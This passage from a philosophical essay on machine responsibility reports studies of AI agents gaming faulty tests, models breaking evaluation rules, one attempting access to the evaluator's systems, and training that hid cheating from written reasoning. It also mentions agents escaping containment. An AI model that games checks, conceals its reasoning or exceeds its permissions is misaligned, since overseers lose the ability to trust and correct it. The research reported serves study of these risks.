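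Washing up is more a matter of etiquette than morality, and the scenes are artificial. But the result matters for responsibility, because an agent that doesn't notice a reason can't act on it. We can still blame a person who overlooks someone else's needs for not paying attention, but it would be harder to blame a robot that way if its vision system could not have picked out the relevant facts.

In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 12 systems to watch first-person video clips, propose what to do next and link each proposal to the facts and reasons that supported it. The systems often suggested a plausible action and found relevant facts, but they struggled to connect the action with the right facts, so they could be right without being able to show why.

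### Cheating that spreads

How models behave while working on a task may reveal more than their answers to moral questions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the faulty test, while a dishonest one could write code that passed it by a trick the instructions forbade.

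When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. The share rose to 94 per cent when they worked in teams and could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

The agents may have copied the cheat because its acceptance looked like permission, or because it showed them a trick that worked. Vaid finds some support for both. On the first explanation, the agents seem like new employees who learn what a firm really tolerates by watching their colleagues, which doesn't excuse employees who know the rule. A warning from an honest teammate, which named the faulty test and the rule, also greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 after a second.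 As in the scenes with the dirty dishes, the models followed a norm much more often once somebody had pointed it out.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it evidently understood the problem. This conduct could come from a concern for honesty or from a trained habit of reporting faults. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so good conduct in one setting may not carry over to others.

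The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI suspects that how often a model cheats depends largely on how its developer trains it. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

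Gogoshin makes reliable conduct the test of responsibility, and by that test these rates count against the models being responsible agents. On most other views they don't, because a moral agent can behave badly. A person who cheats knowing that it is wrong, for example, deserves blame. Whether a model deserves blame depends mainly on whether it recognised a reason not to cheat and could have acted on it.

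AISI saw some models consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway. This looks more like human wrongdoing than anything else in these studies. But the models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which would be an excuse if a person had done the same.

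### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but results from Google suggest that training can make this text an unreliable record of their motives. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's online notes (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words to do with cheating became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. The share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, that share stayed about the same.

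The model had learned to talk less about cheating, but it still cheated as much. If the training had rewarded it for mentioning fairness or other people's welfare, it might have learned to mention them more often without caring more about them. So when a care robot writes that it told a patient the truth because the patient had a right to know, that explanation is weak evidence of its actual reason.

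People also give false accounts of their motives, sometimes sincerely. But experimenters can rerun a model with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person. In Vaid's experiment, agents often justified copying a cheat by claiming in their written reasoning that the team had accepted it. To test this explanation, Vaid showed other agents the same cheat, labelled with a single line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The acceptance was therefore part of the real explanation, but not all of it, since most agents still copied the cheat.

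Vaid also studied a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a *probe*, a simple program that learns to recognise a particular kind of information in a model's internal activity. This one detected the information that cheating was allowed. On its scale, 0 was the reading for a model working alone and 1 was the reading for a model that had been given permission to cheat. The reading was 0.49 when the model was shown a cheat labelled as accepted, and 0.35 when it was shown the same cheat without a label. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this is only modest support for the idea that the model treated acceptance as permission. Similar probes might one day help to show whether a model that mentions a patient's distress uses that information when it decides what to do.

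### What developers aim for

Some developers want their models to do more than produce acceptable outputs. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character and values the company hopes its Claude models will have, asks Claude to take ownership of its behaviour and mistakes. This resembles Darwall's requirement that an accountable agent be able to accept a complaint and blame itself.

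A company's aim of making a model conscientious is not evidence that it has succeeded. When AISI asked Claude Mythos Preview about its conduct in the hacking tests, the model called its cheating unacceptable in one case and acceptable in another. The aim also makes apologies harder to interpret, because a model trained to write like a conscientious agent will probably apologise well whether or not the apology is sincere. It would be better evidence that a model takes responsibility if, after admitting a mistake, it avoided similar mistakes in new situations, without a reminder and with no sign that anyone was checking.

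### A more discriminating test

Researchers could combine the best features of these studies. Suppose they want to know whether a care robot tells the truth for moral reasons. They could put it in a simulated nursing home where a widow with dementia keeps asking when her husband will visit, and give it the job of getting her to eat dinner. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral problem. The researchers would then run the scene many times with small changes:

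1. They reword the instructions, move the scene from Monday to Tuesday, or add an unpleasant smell. The robot's decision should stay the same.
2. They change what is at stake for the widow. In some runs she has asked the staff always to tell her the truth, and in others she has asked them to spare her the news. The robot should take this into account.
3. They let it see that another robot lied to her and that the supervisor approved. If it now lies as well, it was probably following the team more than its own judgment.
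4. They ask for its reason and then remove that reason from the scene. If it says that it told her the truth because she had asked for it, it should be less likely to do so when she hasn't.

Researchers should also give the test to human carers, to learn how consistent we can reasonably expect a robot to be. They should include a few very small models too. If those did as well as the best models, as they did at writing rubrics, the test would probably be measuring something easier than moral competence.

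A robot that passed would have shown much of what Semler means by responding to moral reasons, and Arpaly would have some grounds to ask whether it deserved praise. Véliz would still ask whether it felt anything for the widow, and Keshet would ask whether its words meant anything to it. A robot that failed only the third part would have shown that it could see why the truth mattered to the widow, but it would have lied anyway because a colleague had got away with it.

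## Whether blaming or punishing a machine makes sense, and who answers for harm

If a care robot lies to a widow because another robot got away with it, her daughter will probably want someone to blame. The nursing home may say it used the robot as instructed, and the manufacturer may say nobody taught the robot to lie. Some philosophers think that learning machines will make such excuses true more often, and that blaming the machine instead would make no sense.

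### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man uses a candle normally and burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

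Matthias then supposes that the rover can learn. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground with a record of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to assess the ground ahead. If it drives into a hole, the technician did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Similarly, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor during an important meeting. A robotic dog might learn that galloping saves its battery, and then run into a child.

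A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker must allow them. Matthias thinks programmers are also gradually losing control. They can read and correct the rules in an older expert system, but they can only test a neural network, and they cannot fully test one that keeps learning while it works. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to face a responsibility gap, where machines cause harm and it seems unfair to blame any person.

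Matthias infers too quickly that if the makers could not predict an error, they are not responsible for it. The makers of the robotic dog might not have predicted that it would gallop, but they could surely have predicted that something running around a family's home might run into a child. Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer may be to blame for failing to warn customers about the dangers, but he treats this as a separate point, even though it is often the one that matters. A real responsibility gap seems to arise only when nobody could have foreseen that *kind* of harm, or when everyone had good reason to take a small risk.

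### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

People can live with a responsibility gap when a lift is slow, but Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that they cannot accept one in war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers, knowing they have laid down their weapons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted revenge for the robots the soldiers had destroyed.

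Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

1. *The programmers.* They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, the more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect their work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. *The commanding officer.* Armies hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target. But the officer chose that target, whereas this weapon chose its own.
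3. *The machine.* To hold something responsible is to treat it as open to punishment, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock the robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot's suffering moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. If one did, it would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. A country owes its enemies at least that much, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

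Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison seems to weaken his argument. If a commander sent a ten-year-old out with a rifle, few people would excuse him on the grounds that he couldn't control where the child pointed it. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for using the child, not for each death. Even so, an officer may be to blame for releasing a weapon he can't control.

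Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a different reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare autonomous weapons to bridges. If engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand the worst storm in 500 years and a worse one destroys it, nobody is to blame. On their view, an army may use autonomous weapons that endanger civilians less than human soldiers would and are as safe as technology allows. Cogley objects that a very well-trained battalion might meet the same standard, yet a member who shot prisoners would still deserve blame. The soldier would deserve blame, but the objection succeeds only if the weapon is enough like a soldier.

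### Danaher on the wish for retribution

Insurance could compensate the child whom the robotic dog injured. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks such gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill. The law can make a company pay without proving that it was at fault. He is more concerned with punishment, and argues roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
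2. Robots will cause more harm as they do more of the world's work.
3. The robots will not deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Often their makers won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it.
4. So people will often want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Danaher supports the first step with research by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people may say they favour deterrence but in practice match punishments to what offenders deserve. On the third step, he adds that even guilty makers may not be guilty enough. If a hundred programmers were each a little careless, none of them did anything as bad as killing someone.

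A strict believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but thinks the frustrated wish to punish is still dangerous, because people may punish the wrong person, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also sees an opportunity for those who want less emphasis on retribution in the law. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) call for research into what would satisfy people harmed by AI. This is sensible, because nobody knows whether victims would want a culprit, an apology or an explanation.

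### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the idea that such a gap exists. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting object of blame, then nobody is responsible and there is still no gap.

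This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every harm must have a culprit, but a less good one to the daughter. A nurse who had lied to her mother could have felt ashamed and apologised. When the home replaces the nurse with a robot, there may be nobody who can do that, and the family has lost something even though no guilty person has escaped. How much they have lost depends on how important resentment and apology are. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to older disputes about reactive attitudes such as resentment.

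Others think the gap is no worse than what people already live with. *Find the Gap* (2024) points out that people often have limited knowledge and control of what they do but still hold one another responsible, partly because this helps make them more responsible. Kiener (2025) goes further, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. In the widow's case, they might include the designers who rewarded the robot for keeping patients calm and the manager who left it alone with her all night.

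People could also accept responsibility in advance. In his earlier paper, Danaher considers a rule like the one that makes military commanders answer for their troops. A company would know before releasing an autonomous robot that it would have to answer for what the robot did, and could decide not to release it. Danaher warns that the rule might delay self-driving cars that would save lives, would be hard to apply to software that scattered groups of people build together, and could be unjust. After the Second World War, for example, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them.

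It is fair to make people pay for harm from a risk they accepted, but accepting the risk doesn't make them deserve punishment for a killing. Cogley makes a similar point against the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, who suggests holding whoever deploys a robot strictly liable. A rule can always make someone accountable, but that doesn't show that anyone deserves it.

In his later paper, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. If a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, a nurse who has to choose between them may feel guilty for years, whichever she chooses. Letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt. Many nurses might be grateful, but the family of the patient who died might still want to talk to somebody about the decision.

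### What punishment could do to a machine

Suppose a company runs the same software in 500 care robots, and one of them tells a widow that her dead husband will visit tomorrow. What would punishing that robot achieve?

On the retributive view, wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it. Sparrow infers that a robot that cannot suffer cannot be responsible. But a murderer who falls into a permanent coma cannot suffer either, and he is still to blame for the murder. Sparrow could reply that a court could have punished the murderer before the coma, whereas nobody could ever have punished the robot. It is unclear why this difference should affect what the robot deserves.

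Cogley thinks some future robots could deserve blame without feeling anything. They would have "machine guilt", a state that registers that an act was wrong and how wrong it was, and leads the robot to revise its view of similar acts. Such a robot could recognise criticism as correct and admit its fault, at least within the kind of work it was built for. Cogley grants that people could not strictly punish it, because punishment has to harm the offender. If they were disappointed that it didn't hurt, he says, that would count against their wish to hurt it. That seems unfair to retributivists, who can think that a murderer ought to suffer and still take no pleasure in the suffering. Machine guilt would also be no more than an error signal unless the robot understood the criticism and didn't just adjust to it.

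Deterrence works only on something that can foresee a penalty and wants to avoid it. The company could tell the other 499 robots that it had deleted the first one for lying, but changing their software would be simpler. The threat could also give a robot that wanted to avoid deletion a reason to conceal its lies. In Google's small training run, pressure on what a model wrote made it mention cheating less often, but it kept cheating.

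Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether courts could hold an AI system directly guilty of a crime when they cannot identify a guilty person behind it. They think this might deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system. But fining a company would deter it more directly. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI would have too many drawbacks and change the law too radically. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

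Engineers can reform a machine by retraining it, but they would do the same to a robot that was merely faulty, so reform in this sense doesn't require blame. The philosopher Jean Hampton thought that punishment should teach offenders why an act was wrong and leave them free to accept or reject the lesson. Rewriting a robot's values leaves it no such freedom. If the values were really its own, the engineers would be doing to it what the brainwashers did to Beth. So although rewriting a machine's values is the most effective way to reform it, we would object to this if the machine were a moral agent.

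Protecting other patients doesn't require blame either. The home can switch the robot off, as an owner might put down a dangerous dog. Locking up a burglar stops him from burgling anyone, but 499 other robots might still tell the same lie after this one is switched off. If the company has published the software for anyone to download, it may never be able to withdraw every copy.

The remaining purpose of punishment is condemnation. When a court convicts someone, it tells the victim and everyone else that what happened to her was wrong, and Abbott and Sarch count this among the possible benefits of punishing AI. A formal decision to delete the robot might assure the daughter that people took the lie seriously. But for Antony Duff, who defends this view of punishment, the censure is also addressed to the offender, and punishing a robot that couldn't understand it would do little more than send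 a message to other people. Deleting the robot might also suggest that it had acted alone. The home's director could condemn the lie just as publicly by apologising for it.

### Which copy to blame

Engineers might discover that any of the 500 robots would have told the widow the same lie, though only one did. We don't punish a woman for her twin's theft, even if we are sure she would have done the same in her sister's place. So if any robot deserves blame, it is the one that lied, but the company has to fix all 500 to protect patients.

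It is not always clear which one lied. John Locke argued in 1694 that what makes someone the same person, and so answerable for a past act, is being conscious of having done it, not having the same body. He thought that punishing Socrates awake for thoughts he had only while asleep, and never knew about, would be as wrong as punishing one twin for what the other did. If stored memories play a similar role in robots, the company could create some odd cases:

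- It restores the robot from a backup made the day before the lie. The restored robot has the same body and serial number, but it has no memory of lying.
- It copies the robot's memory into two new bodies the day after the lie. Both robots remember telling it, and neither has a better claim to be the liar.
- It retrains the robot. The new version remembers the lie but would never tell it now. It may be a reformed offender, or it may be more like a stranger who has read the offender's diary.

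Derek Parfit discussed a human version of the second case, in which a surgeon puts each half of a man's brain into a different body. He thought it mattered how strongly each resulting person was connected to the original man by memory, character and intention, and that it made little difference which of them, if either, was that man. By that standard, both robots might be to blame for one lie, and the retrained robot might be less to blame.

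Chatbots make it even harder to identify what to blame or punish. The same trained model may hold millions of conversations at once, and a harmful one may end long before anybody complains about it. Blaming the model means blaming something that is also behaving well in nearly all of its other conversations, and blaming only the model as it ran in the harmful conversation means blaming something that no longer exists.

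This does not rule out a responsible machine, since a company could build a robot with one body, a continuous memory and no backup. But to be accountable in Watson's or Darwall's sense, a being must still be there when someone complains about what it did, and many present systems are not designed to persist in that way.

### Excuses and scapegoats

Johnson and Bryson worry that people will use machines to escape blame. Danaher describes how a manufacturer might encourage this. He cites experiments in which people held a robot more responsible when it looked more human and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A company that wanted its robots to take the blame could therefore give them faces and keep them from explaining themselves.

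The opposite danger is that people who are sure a machine cannot be to blame will unfairly blame the person nearest to it. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her correctly, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking away. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

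The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the human operator takes the blame and protects the company and its technology. Vasquez had neglected her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but few people could do that job well for hours on end.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, considers the instinct to look for a human scapegoat too simple a response to modern technology. He was writing after reports that AI agents had escaped their containment and entered other systems without permission. Such an agent combines a language model with tools from several suppliers, and Burgess says it may be impossible to trace its decision to any particular person. He suggests that people might come to treat AI agents first as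 artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. Meanwhile, he holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, and its users responsible for choosing to rely on it. That could also create scapegoats, because someone who accepted the terms without reading them may have had less control over the agent than anyone else involved.

The risk of scapegoating is a good reason not to assume that a person must be to blame, but it isn't evidence that the machine is. If Vasquez had been watching the road and still had no time to brake, she would have been innocent, but that wouldn't have made the car's software any more capable of guilt. If the car had been a moral agent, both it and Uber could have been to blame, like the drunk teenager and the father who lent him the car.

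### Legal persons and moral agents

A legal person is anything the law allows to have rights and duties of its own, such as the right to own property, sign contracts or be a party to a lawsuit. Newborn babies, companies and the Whanganui River are all legal persons, but babies and rivers are not moral agents. A moral agent can also lack legal personhood. Madison's account of American slavery describes people whom the law held guilty of crimes while treating them as property in other respects.

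A country could make robots legal persons without believing that they deserve blame. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* (2022) separates responsibility that depends on merit from liability that the law assigns for the sake of its effects. Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like companies is partly about merit. According to Gogoshin, List thinks a machine could have something that functions like a company's ethics committee, and so be responsible for its choices. It would not automatically gain the protections that conscious beings have. However, few robots have money to pay their debts, as companies can.

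### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow the discount after the journey. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, so Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small claims.

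The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its decision of February 2024, the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The airline owed its customers reasonable care and had not done enough to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

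The tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot could deserve blame. If a human clerk had given the same answer, Air Canada would probably still have had to pay, even though the clerk could also have been at fault. The case is therefore weak evidence for the tool view of moral agency, but better evidence that customers gain nothing when a company calls its software independent, because a chatbot with no money could not have refunded Moffatt's fare.

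### Electronic persons and the law in 2026

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. The Parliament was concerned mainly with who would pay, and it could have proposed the status without believing that a robot could feel guilt or deserve to feel it.

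More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against giving robots legal personality. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and would help manufacturers avoid liability. The European Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The European Union instead revised its product liability law to cover software, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

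Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws determine who can be a party to a lawsuit in those states, but a law cannot settle whether a machine deserves blame.

California law directly bars the kind of excuse that Air Canada's argument implied. Since January 2026, people and companies that develop, modify or use an AI system have been unable to defend themselves in court by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the harm.

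Congress has not passed a general law on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft in early December. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, if an AI agent broke into someone's computer, the victim would not have to show that the developer intended the break-in, and the court would not have to decide whether the agent did.
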